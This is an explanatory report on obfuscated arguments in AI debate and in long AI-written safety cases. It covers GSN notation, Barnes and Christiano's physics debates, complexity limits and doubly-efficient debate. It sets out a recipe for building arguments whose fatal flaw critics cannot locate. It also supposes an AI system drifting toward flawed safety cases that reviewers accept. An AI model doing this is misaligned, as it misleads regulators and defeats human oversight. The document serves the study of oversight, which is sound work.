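# Obfuscated arguments in long AI-written safety cases

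## Safety cases, AI debate and the problem in brief

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have worked with safety cases for decades, and some AI companies have promised to produce them, or something like them, for their most capable models. Suppose an AI system writes a safety case with four hundred claims, the lower ones supporting the higher ones, and the top claim is that a new model is safe to release. A reviewer carefully checks forty claims chosen at random and finds that all forty hold. But the top claim is false, because the argument depends on a false claim she didn't check. A random sample of forty would miss that claim nine times in ten. The AI system that wrote the case may be unable to find the error, and so may a second AI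 system set to attack the case. Researchers who study debates between AI systems call this an obfuscated argument.

### Safety cases and how engineers write them down

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, which requires the argument to show that a system is acceptably safe for one stated application in the environment where it will run. A model that is safe as a coding assistant on a closed network may not be safe as an assistant in a virology laboratory, so a safety case for the first use does not cover the second.

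Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries followed after their own disasters, including offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Regulators were meant to set the goals and let developers show how they meet them, since developers know the technology best and detailed rules soon fall behind it. This means that the developer seeking permission also writes the argument for granting it.

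A review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 warned that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues concede that industries have adopted safety cases because the method looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI developers tend to write safety cases around the decision to release a model, whereas engineers in older industries maintain one from the first design to decommissioning, which can make it very long. Even so, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, listed Google DeepMind among the companies committed to safety cases for future models above certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI among those committed to similar documents.

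The reasoning part of a safety case, which links its top claim to the evidence, is the assurance argument. Engineers often draw it as a diagram, and the commonest way of doing so is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The reference text is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021); SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineers' body. In GSN a claim is a "goal", a "strategy" describes how a goal follows from the goals below it, and a "solution" is a reference to an item of evidence. A case for an AI coding agent might begin with these five nodes:

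- Goal G1: The agent is acceptably safe to run unattended on the company's own code.
- Strategy S1: Argument over each route by which the agent could cause serious harm.
- Goal G2: The agent cannot reach any computer outside its sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which it runs).
- Goal G3: The agent does not plant security holes in the code that it writes.
- Solution Sn1: Report of the penetration test on the sandbox.

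G1 is at the top, S1 is below it, and G2 and G3 are below S1. The test report goes under G2, because GSN allows a solution under a goal but not under a strategy. G3 has nothing under it yet, which the author would mark with a small hollow diamond. Boxes at the side hold context (which version of the agent, on which network), assumptions, and justifications. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and it applies to all of the argument below the point where it is attached. The obvious assumption here is that the two routes to harm are the only credible ones.

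The author draws G2 and G3 under G1 to assert that G1 is established if both are true. The notation does not test that assertion, and SCSC warns that writing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true. The tree is also a conjunctive argument, which means it fails if any of its sub-claims is false. If G3 is false, G1 might still be true, but this argument no longer supports it. The claims at the bottom of the tree, which someone has to judge directly or support with evidence, are called its leaves.

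The main alternative to GSN is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation that the safety consultancy Adelard developed and describes in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". The tree has much the same shape as in GSN, but the step between levels matters more. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes arguments as bridging rules that lead from what is known or assumed to the claim, with "side claims" that give the extra grounds on which a rule applies.

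Both notations can include defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), an early trial of a language model as a reviewer, sorts defeaters by which of these they attack. In the coding agent's safety case, a rebutting defeater would be that the agent contacted an outside server last week, which would make G2 false. An undermining defeater would be that the testers examined an older sandbox, which would make the report poor evidence. An undercutting defeater would be that the agent could talk an employee into running harmful code for it, in which case G1 could be false even if G2 and G3 are both true.

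According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team behind a safety case can refute a defeater, sustain it and change the argument or the system, or accept it as a residual doubt; the case is incomplete until the team has done one of these for every potential defeater. This is sensible, but it only works on doubts that somebody has managed to state, such as the three defeaters above, which each point at a particular node or step.

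### Debate between AI systems

An assessor can, with effort, follow the argument for a railway signalling system, but human judges may be unable to follow what advanced AI systems do, even when the systems explain themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) responds to this worry by proposing that two such systems argue in front of a human. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The human decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. Irving and his colleagues intended debate as a training method. They hoped that, after enough games, a system would give honest answers because honest answers win, and that nobody would need to hold the debate in everyday use.

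"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather, because the debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints. The debaters choose that path by looking for the weakest spot in each other's case. A debater therefore needs to show a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, whereas a human debating competition would penalise a speaker who left the others unanswered.

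An advocate writes and defends an argument, a critic looks for flaws in it, and a judge decides whether to accept it. For a safety case, the judge is the reviewer or regulator, and the advocate has traditionally been the developer's safety team. In this report, the advocate is an AI system, and the critic may be a person or another AI system.

In a recursive debate, the advocate splits a claim into sub-claims, the critic picks one to dispute, and the advocate splits that one again, until they reach a claim the judge can settle alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a piece of software. The critic alleges that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The advocate traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, a call to a library. When the advocate cites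 the library's documentation, the critic answers that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up a version number, without reading the rest of the code.

If every claim splits in two, a debate can reach any one of about five hundred leaves in nine rounds, so the judge has to check far less than the whole argument. Checking one leaf, such as a version number, gives her evidence about the others only because the critic was free to choose a different branch. A capable critic would have steered the debate towards a worse fault if there had been one, so if the advocate survives on the branch the critic chose, the other branches are presumably sound. The judge's trust in everything she has not read therefore depends on the critic's skill in choosing.

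Irving and colleagues hoped that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they called it an empirical question whether this holds in any given setting. For this to hold for arguments, an argument for a false conclusion must contain a flaw, and a capable critic must be able to point to it. Logic guarantees that a deductive argument for a false conclusion has a flaw, since either a premise is false or a step does not follow, but it does not guarantee that a critic can point to the flaw. In their 2018 paper, they supported the proposal with a mathematical result about debaters with unlimited computing power. They also gave one condition for success, that the two sides be roughly equal in strength, because an advocate much stronger than its critic might tell lies that the critic cannot refute.

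Its one reported experiment could not test the second part very hard. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed, each revealing one pixel at a time to a judge program that saw nothing else. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% when the programs revealed six pixels in total and the lying one committed to its false digit in advance. But the programs could not lie about a pixel, and their arguments had no chain of sub-claims in which a flaw could be hard to find.

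### What makes an argument obfuscated

An obfuscated argument has a fatal flaw that neither advocate nor critic can feasibly locate, even if both know it exists. The 2018 condition that the two sides be evenly matched does not prevent this.

Barnes and Christiano, who encountered the problem in 2020 while running debates between people, named it and gave the first full description in *Debate update*. Their toy example, slightly tightened here, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody is expected to find by any known method. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so it must have a prime factor below its square root. An advocate who wants to deny this picks some number X in that range and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root. The critic can prove that one of these claims is false. To say which,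 it would need to know whether the factor lies below or above X, and the advocate does not know this either. Anyone who could always answer that question could halve the range repeatedly and find the factor in about a thousand rounds.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the critic could explain that factoring is notoriously hard, so its failure to locate the flaw means little. Their general conditions are more demanding. A few bad steps ruin the argument, and it is too large for anyone to find them by looking through it. Neither side knows where they are, so an honest critic can say at most that any given step has a small chance of being wrong. The critic also has no way to convince the judge that its failure to find the flaw is unsurprising.

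The last condition causes the most trouble, because every such case has an honest counterpart in which a long, conjunctive argument is entirely sound and a critic in bad faith insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, an advocate who rates the risk of error as low, and a critic who rates it as high but cannot locate the error. Any step she checks will be correct in the sound argument and almost always correct in the flawed one. In the vocabulary of safety cases, the critic has a doubt but no defeater, or at best a defeater that would apply equally well to any long document.

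Some more familiar faults can look like obfuscated arguments. An advocate may lie about a single fact, for example by citing a test that nobody ran. This is serious, but the advocate knows where the lie is, and a critic who asks for the test records will find it. An advocate may also be vague. If "acceptable" safety in G1 has no threshold, the advocate can switch to whichever meaning is convenient when challenged. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to keep a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which does not know what has been said since. The debater must then settle on one meaning or contradict itself. This does not help with obfuscated arguments, because each of their claims can be precise.

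Length alone does not make an argument hard to check. A table of ten thousand sums with one error is long, but a short program will find the error. A long argument may also be robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its claims are false, and then checking a few at random is informative. Conversely, the RSA argument has only two claims, and it becomes long when someone tries to expand them into steps that a judge could verify one by one.

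An argument can be obfuscated without anyone intending to obscure it, despite what the word suggests. Writers on debate call the debater who argues for the false answer "dishonest", but that debater need not know where its argument breaks, or even that the answer is false. Barnes and Christiano mention incorrect mathematical proofs that mathematicians believed for years, presumably including the people who wrote them. An AI system trained with a reward whenever reviewers accept its safety cases would get the same reward for a sound case as for one with a flaw nobody could find, and it could drift towards producing the second kind without any plan to deceive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think debates are likely to end in obfuscation in some settings, because it emerged without prompting in the earlier experiments. However, those debaters were people, and some of them had been assigned to defend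 a wrong answer, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often a machine without that task would produce an obfuscated argument by accident.

Buhl and colleagues have already connected safety cases and AI debate by sketching how a developer might argue that a system is safe because it learned honesty through debate. One of their key assumptions is that the debates used in training are free of obfuscated arguments, which would corrupt the training signal. Humans wrote that sketch, but when an AI system writes the safety case, obfuscated arguments can appear in the document on which the regulator has to base its decision.

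## How an obfuscated argument is built

The evidence that people can build such arguments comes from physics debates that a small team at OpenAI ran in 2019 and 2020, with humans in every role. The team wanted rules that would let a layperson get the right answer from two experts when one of them is lying. Whenever the liars found a trick that worked, the team changed the rules to stop it, but it never found a rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

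### Debates about icebergs and water pipes

*Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' account of their work in 2019, describes two debaters who understand physics and a judge who doesn't. One debater honestly defends the right answer, while the other defends a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the debaters argue about whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

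The judges had to be careful readers who were bad at physics, but online workers who were bad at physics were often careless too. For the later debates, Barnes and Christiano accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

In the earliest debates both sides wrote free text, and even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was right. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or ask a new one to regain control. So the team divided debates into rounds. In each round, both sides made two to four short claims and objected to each other's claims, and the next round addressed only one objection. The judge decided the whole debate on its last round, when the disputed claim was meant to be narrow enough to assess.

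This structure made ambiguity more useful to a liar. In a debate about a melting iceberg, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the trapped air when defending one claim, and only the ice when defending another. A judge who saw only one of the two passages had no reason to object. To counter this, the team introduced cross-examination, the questioning of saved copies of a debater. Humans can't be copied, so one version of the rules brought in a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement and had to explain what the statement meant.

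The team also changed the scoring. Debaters had to give up a little of their score to choose the next branch, because a liar could otherwise keep the debate going indefinitely. Barnes explained the idea in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021). An honest debater who knows where the mistake is recovers the points on reaching it, whereas a liar attacking a sound argument loses points every round and never finds a mistake. The team also had to decide how to score probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team therefore adopted a proper scoring rule, under which debaters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

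These rules help an honest debater show the judge a flaw the debater has already found, but they do little for a debater who can't find it. Barnes ran into this difficulty while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that, without friction, the two jets must reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle (fluid that flows faster has lower pressure) that one pipe has higher pressure and therefore squirts water further. Friction couldn't explain the conflict, because Bernoulli's principle assumes that no energy is lost. The second argument had to contain a mistake, but as the honest debater she couldn't identify it.

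Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem and left it open. A year later, it was Barnes and Christiano's main finding. They acknowledged that Irving and others had raised the general problem years before, that the best strategy in a debate can require more computing than any debater has. They presented as new the finding that dishonest humans, arguing in ordinary language, could frequently create such situations. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises a related theoretical worry about plausible but misleading arguments that take so long to refute that the judge runs out of patience. In that scenario the honest side has a refutation and needs more time to give it, whereas Barnes had no refutation of the argument about the pipes.

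### The recipe

Barnes and Christiano describe the construction as a procedure that an advocate can repeat as often as necessary:

1. Start with an answer to defend, which may or may not be true.
2. Find a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that assuming it would help to support the answer even if it is false.
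4. Assert the sub-claim, and assert that it implies the answer.
5. Defend whichever of these two assertions the critic disputes in the same way.

The argument about the pipes has the same structure as step 4. Its sub-claim is that one pipe has higher pressure, and its implication is that higher pressure makes the water go further.

The 50% figure matters because the critic will dispute whichever assertion looks weaker. Suppose the answer is wrong and exactly one of the two assertions is false at every split. If the critic picks the false one 90% of the time, a debate of five splits ends at the flaw 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). If the critic guesses at random, that falls to 3%. An advocate therefore wants sub-claims that leave the critic as undecided as possible.

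After many repetitions, either the critic has steered the debate to a true claim, which the advocate can defend honestly, or the advocate has accumulated false but relevant claims that the rules allow it to assume. With enough of those false claims, it is easy to argue for something false. The advocate doesn't need to know which has happened, but it does need a good sense of what neither side knows, which is a different skill from lying well about a known fact.

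### The recipe in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where one can count the false claims exactly. Let F be a false statement that the advocate has to defend. The advocate picks a statement A that both sides consider 50% likely and makes two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

The arrow means "implies" in the logical sense, so A ⇒ F is false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, claim (2) is true if and only if A is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and a critic who knows nothing about A can't tell which.

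The advocate now needs support for both. To defend (1), it picks another statement B, again 50% likely, and for (2) it picks a statement C:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Each pair consists of a premise and a conditional stating that if the premise is true, the claim above the pair is true. If both members of a pair are true, the claim above them must therefore be true. As the table shows, exactly one of the four leaves is false in every case.

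| Is A true? | Next statement that matters | False leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | C is true | (2.1) |
| Yes | C is false | (2.2) |
| No | B is true | (1.1) |
| No | B is false | (1.2) |

In the first row, A is true and F is false, so A ⇒ F is false. C is true, so (2.1) is false because it is an implication from a true statement to a false one. (2.2) has the false statement A ⇒ F as its premise, and an implication with a false premise counts as true. (1.1) and (1.2) are also true because their conclusion, A, is true. The other rows work the same way, and if A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of one quarter.

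The pattern continues to any depth, because any claim X in the tree can be split, using a new statement Y, into Y ⇒ X and (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, both parts are true whatever Y is. If X is false, the first part is true only if Y is false, and the second only if Y is true, so exactly one part is false. (The top split uses A alone, which has the same effect because F is false.) Since the tree starts with a single false claim, every level contains exactly one. After d levels, one of the 2^d leaves is false. With ten levels, that is one leaf in 1,024.

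To follow the false claim down the tree, the critic would need to know A, then either B or C, then one more statement at each further level. That is only d yes-or-no facts, but the advocate chose each one because the critic didn't know it.

One of the 2020 rule changes allows debaters to state conditional probabilities, so the critic can describe this predicament accurately. The critic can say that A is 50% likely and that, if A is true, A ⇒ F has no chance of being true, which means the two claims can't both hold. But the debate still has to continue on just one of the claims, and the critic has to choose it without knowing which one is false.

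The example doesn't show how such a debate would end. A real debate needs leaves that a judge can settle, but nobody can check a leaf like B ⇒ A without learning something about A or B, and the advocate picked those statements because nobody knew whether they were true.

### Leaves that a judge can check

The argument about RSA-2048 has such leaves. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the advocate splits the range of possible factors at a point chosen so that a factor seems equally likely to lie above or below it. The advocate then splits whichever half the critic disputes, and this repeats until a single candidate is left. The judge divides RSA-2048 by that candidate, almost certainly gets a remainder, and concludes that the advocate was right.

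The quick test that proves the number composite (not prime) doesn't help the critic choose a half, because it doesn't produce a factor or show where one lies. The simplest such test relies on a theorem of Fermat's. If a number N above 2 is prime, then 2 raised to the power N − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. A computer can calculate the remainder very quickly even for a number of this size, and any remainder other than 1 proves that N is composite.

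The honest debater can also present this test as an argument of its own. In Barnes and Christiano's version, it has two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it classifies a number as composite. The dishonest debater can then say that one of these steps is wrong without knowing which, just as the honest debater said of the dishonest debater's argument.

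A reader of the post asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest argument. The objection is a good one for this example, and Barnes more or less conceded it to Filan, saying that a mistake in the proof of a primality test would be much easier to find than the factors. But a complaint about a short proof can sound like a complaint about a search that nobody can complete, and in other subjects a judge may not know which kind of task she faces.

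An obfuscated argument can also contain several errors if they are rare. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a counting problem. Both debaters know how many numbers in a long range have some property. They can also count exactly within short stretches, but they usually have to estimate for longer ones. The dishonest debater claims a total that is slightly too high and, at every split, divides the surplus evenly between the two halves. Once the stretches are short enough to count, only a few scattered ones have wrong counts. If the total is too high by eight and the range has 1,024 short stretches, a critic who chooses branches at random will reach a wrong count in fewer than one debate in a hundred.

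### Why honest arguments look the same

The physics arguments don't contain a famously hard problem that would alert a reader. Barnes and Christiano published argument trees for wrong answers to three puzzles, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could do the same for every physics question they had studied. Each node in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answer is supposed to follow from the dishonest answers to the questions below it. A flaw is a dishonest answer that doesn't follow from those below it, or one that is obviously worse than the honest answer. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws except to look over every node, and at the early splits they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained the mistake.

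Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments in the same format to see whether they were shorter or more natural than obfuscated ones. The honest arguments already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement at any leaf was over a claim that one debater thought was about 100% likely and the other thought was 96% likely. To favour the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim about a subject she didn't understand, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

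It is easy to see where such a demanding figure comes from. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9%, the dishonest debater says 96%, and the score is logarithmic, so that debaters gain or lose according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turns out to be the case. If the judge believes the claim with probability p, she expects the honest debater to score better only if

p × ln(0.999 / 0.96) > (1 − p) × ln(0.04 / 0.001).

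This requires p to be above about 98.9%. A judge who is 97% sure of a true claim, which would be impressive for a layperson, would still side with the liar.

The same small disagreement appears when the argument is flawed. An honest critic who knows that one of 32 leaves is false, but not which one, should give each leaf about a 97% chance of being true, while the advocate gives each 100%. A dishonest critic can also give 97% for each leaf of a sound 32-leaf argument, so the judge can't use these numbers to tell a flawed argument from a sound one.

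The second of the two honest arguments, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes when only one of its branches had reached a leaf. Barnes and Christiano thought that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge examined one particular node, because they hadn't thought hard enough about which quotations from Wikipedia could support it. They would have had to rebuild that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg. So a judge who finds a badly supported node can't be sure that the argument is dishonest.

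They also considered whether an obfuscated argument could be detected by how it differs from the debater's real reasons for holding the belief, but honest arguments often differ from those reasons too. A physicist may see the answer at once through a shortcut she has learned from experience to trust. To persuade a layperson, she has to justify the shortcut or do without it, and either choice makes the argument longer and less like her own thinking.

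### Arguing that the whole tree is suspicious

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater should stop looking for the flaw and start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be impossible to defend in a debate. A physicist who has solved many problems may correctly sense that one approach will get messy and another will be clean, but have no argument that a judge could follow.

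How serious this is probably depends on the subject and on how much the judge knows. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might notice something fishy herself, such as the advocate using forces where an argument from energy would normally be simpler, but in a debate about quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looked like.

Her reply shows that the suggestion can fail, but not that it usually will. A judge could learn to trust an expert's suspicion of an argument without understanding it if she knew how often that expert had been right about other arguments. This would require a set of arguments whose soundness someone had independently established.

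Warning the judge may not be enough. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested human judges on debates that exploited known biases. Judges who were familiar with the bias followed it as often as those who weren't, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time. The experiment didn't involve long argument trees, so it is only indirect evidence that a general warning about obfuscation would fail to protect a judge.

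### How well the finding has held up

There is much less evidence that people can do this frequently than there is for the logic. Barnes and Christiano present example trees but don't count how often judges accepted them or how often independent experts failed to find the flaw. When a reader asked whether they had shown the trees to other experts, Barnes answered "Not systematically" and said she would be excited to see such experiments. She also told Filan that her team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written a number of these arguments, "eyeballed" them, and concluded that someone who practised could become good at writing them. She was pessimistic herself but didn't think that other people should necessarily be convinced.

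Barnes had planned a more demanding test. In August 2020, she asked for volunteers to attack the debate rules, starting with a small pilot. If the rules survived, she intended to recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. By the spring of 2021, she was no longer working on debate. Nobody appears to have since given a new group of physicists a mixture of sound and obfuscated trees and measured how often they could find the flaws. That experiment would settle the question for human debaters. Even if it showed that the strategy fails for people, some doubt would remain about AI systems, since Barnes thought the strategy might suit a machine better than a person.

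The research organisation Ought (2020) split short arguments about film reviews, at most two levels deep, into single steps and showed each participant only one step. *Evaluating arguments one step at a time*, a summary of the work, reports that participants could identify some of the invalid arguments because a step looked implausible. No step stands out in an obfuscated argument, so this result is little evidence that people could identify one.

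Two later studies of reading comprehension came to opposite conclusions about debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges were most accurate when they saw no arguments and weren't strongly encouraged to abstain. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got better results with longer, interactive debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges, who hadn't read the story, picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single expert who defended the wrong answer half the time.

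This is the best evidence here that debate between people can work, but the task gave the dishonest debater little chance to build an obfuscated argument. Both debaters could read the whole story and quote passages that the judge knew were genuine, so the honest debater could search a text of a few thousand words for the decisive evidence. Even so, in 46% of the cases that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Michael and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer as debaters become more skilled. That is reasonable when the evidence can be found, but in the physics debates the honest debater was already an expert.

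Debate researchers have treated the problem as real without waiting for a replication. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training AI debaters helped judges, but doesn't rule out that stronger models will discover obfuscated arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an opponent who can do no better than guess at random, and calls the search for a better protocol an area of active research. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate the difficulty in computational terms, saying that a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little computation but leaves an honest opponent with an intractable problem.

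## How much a critic with limited computing can check

The 2018 mathematical case for debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing. Such a critic can always find the flaw in a bad argument, so obfuscation is impossible. Real AI systems have limited computing, so a judge can safely conclude much less from a debate between them.

### What unlimited debaters could prove to a judge

Complexity theory sorts questions into classes by the resources needed to settle them. A procedure is polynomial if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the question's length, such as its cube. It is exponential if, for example, the number of steps doubles with each added symbol. For a question of 100 symbols, cubing the length gives a million steps, while doubling with each symbol gives about 10^30. Irving and colleagues modelled the human judge as a polynomial procedure that returns true or false.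 The classes that matter for debate differ in the help such a judge receives.

| Class | Help for the judge | What she can decide |
|---|---|---|
| P | None | Questions that she can work out in polynomial time |
| NP | Someone shows her a proposed solution | Questions whose solutions she can check in polynomial time, even if she could never find them |
| MA | Someone shows her a written proof, and she may check it using random choices | Questions with a proof of polynomial length that she can check with a small risk of error |
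| PSPACE | Two unlimited debaters take polynomially many turns | Questions that a computer could settle with polynomial memory, however long it took |
| NEXP | Two unlimited debaters, with cross-examination | Questions whose proof may be exponentially long, provided that she can check any single step |

Counting prime numbers shows how debate can settle questions in PSPACE. Suppose the question is exactly how many primes there are below 2^400. The advocate states a count for the whole range and another for its lower half, which together fix the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. The critic names that half, and the advocate splits it the same way. After 400 rounds only one number remains. The judge has to do only some addition and subtraction and test whether that one number is prime.

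The critic has much more to do because it must know in every round which half-count is wrong. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2^200 steps (about 10^60). A critic that can't run that many steps has to guess, like the critic of the argument about RSA-2048.

Barnes and Christiano report that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Without it, an advocate who defends an exponentially long proof shows only the parts on one path through it, and could invent each part to fit those already shown. Cross-examination lets the critic question separate copies of the advocate about different parts. The copies can't coordinate, so an invented proof is likely to produce contradictions.

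The judge can get by with reading very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits she has to read. If one debater writes down the result of every step of a computation and the other names a faulty step, she reads about 23 bits for a computation of a million steps. Twenty of them give the location of the step, and three give its result and its two inputs. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether it holds without that assumption.

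### What is left when the debaters are limited

Nobody expected real systems to have unlimited computing, and Irving and colleagues called their results only analogies. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a trained system would compactly represent problems that would take exponentially many steps to spell out for a human. A debate would then spell out only the disputed parts.

They came to think this hope "overly optimistic". If the honest debater's computing is limited, they argue, a judge can essentially trust only those conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources. For polynomial-time debaters, this means the class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin, who is not trusted, supplies a proof, and Arthur checks it using random coin tosses. A true claim must have a proof that Arthur accepts with probability above two thirds, while any proof of a false claim must have less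 than a one-third chance of being accepted. Repeating the check makes errors rarer. Merlin can write out the whole proof because its length is polynomial. Debate could reach beyond MA to PSPACE and NEXP because the critic was able to navigate an argument too long for anyone to write down.

This argument covers the debate rules known in 2020 and doesn't prove that no better rules exist. Barnes and Christiano admit that being confined to MA might seem like an academic concern, but they think it explains serious problems in their experiments. An expert is often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but much less often able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that establishes that confidence and that a layperson can verify at every step.

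### Finding a flaw by chance

If nothing about the leaves suggests which one is false, a critic can only check them at random. Suppose that an argument has N leaves, of which k are false, and the critic checks m different ones. The chance of missing every false leaf is the number of ways to choose m leaves from the N − k true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose m from all N. With a single false leaf, the chance of finding it is simply m/N. For 1,024 leaves, the formula gives these figures:

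| False leaves | Chance that 50 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 973 |
| 10 | about 40% | 264 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 29 |

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random search would reveal a flaw. This holds if the argument is small enough for the critic to find even a single flaw. It also holds if the argument is robust, meaning that only a large number of false claims could overturn its conclusion, because a modest number of checks will then probably reveal one of them.

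Barnes and Christiano measure an argument's size against the computing available in training, so even a small argument may be too long for a person to read. They reason that with enough computing, both sides could write out their entire proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human check every step. The checker would have to be very accurate, though. If it wrongly rejected one sound step in a thousand, it would raise about a thousand false alarms in an argument of a million steps, which would make a real flaw hard to find.

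They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small enough or robust enough. They don't count such decisions, so this is a judgement, but it is plausible for arguments that depend on every leaf.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines a computation as robust if its result stays the same when up to a small fraction ε of the human judgements it relies on are wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi prove that a judge can verify a single AI system's work on a robust computation without an opposing system. In one version, which assumes that the system being checked has limited computing, the judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε. Established proof techniques check the mechanical steps between those judgements. The paper also cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for all computations. If the result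 depends on every human judgement being right, the judge has to check all of them.

They think robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes can change isn't much use. They suggest that repetition could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps with scattered mistakes, but it won't stop a lie concentrated in one place. Suppose an argument needs the right answer to each of 400 questions, and five people answer each one. An advocate who misreports three of the 2,000 answers, all to the same question, can still change the result. To make the argument robust, its author would have to structure it so that no single question decides the outcome.

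### Writing the whole argument out

An honest debater with limited computing can be sure of winning if the advocate has to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, turn this idea into a protocol with proved guarantees. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. Answering a question then means following a set of instructions in ordinary language, some of which call for a human judgement. In the simplest version:

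1. The advocate carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Where they call for a human judgement, it predicts what a human would say.
2. The critic names one step that it considers wrong and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, consulting a human at most once. The advocate wins if the step is correct, and the critic wins if it isn't.

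If the instructions take T steps, an honest debater needs computing time proportional to T log T, which is slightly more than it takes to follow them once. The number of human judgements in the debate doesn't grow with T. The honest side always wins, even if its opponent has unlimited computing. "Doubly efficient" means efficient in both the debaters' computing and the judge's effort.

The result also covers questions where the advocate must produce and justify its own plan. The advocate first writes down the plan and its justification, and the debate is then about the instructions for checking them. The theorem assumes that an honest advocate already has a good plan, so finding one takes additional computation.

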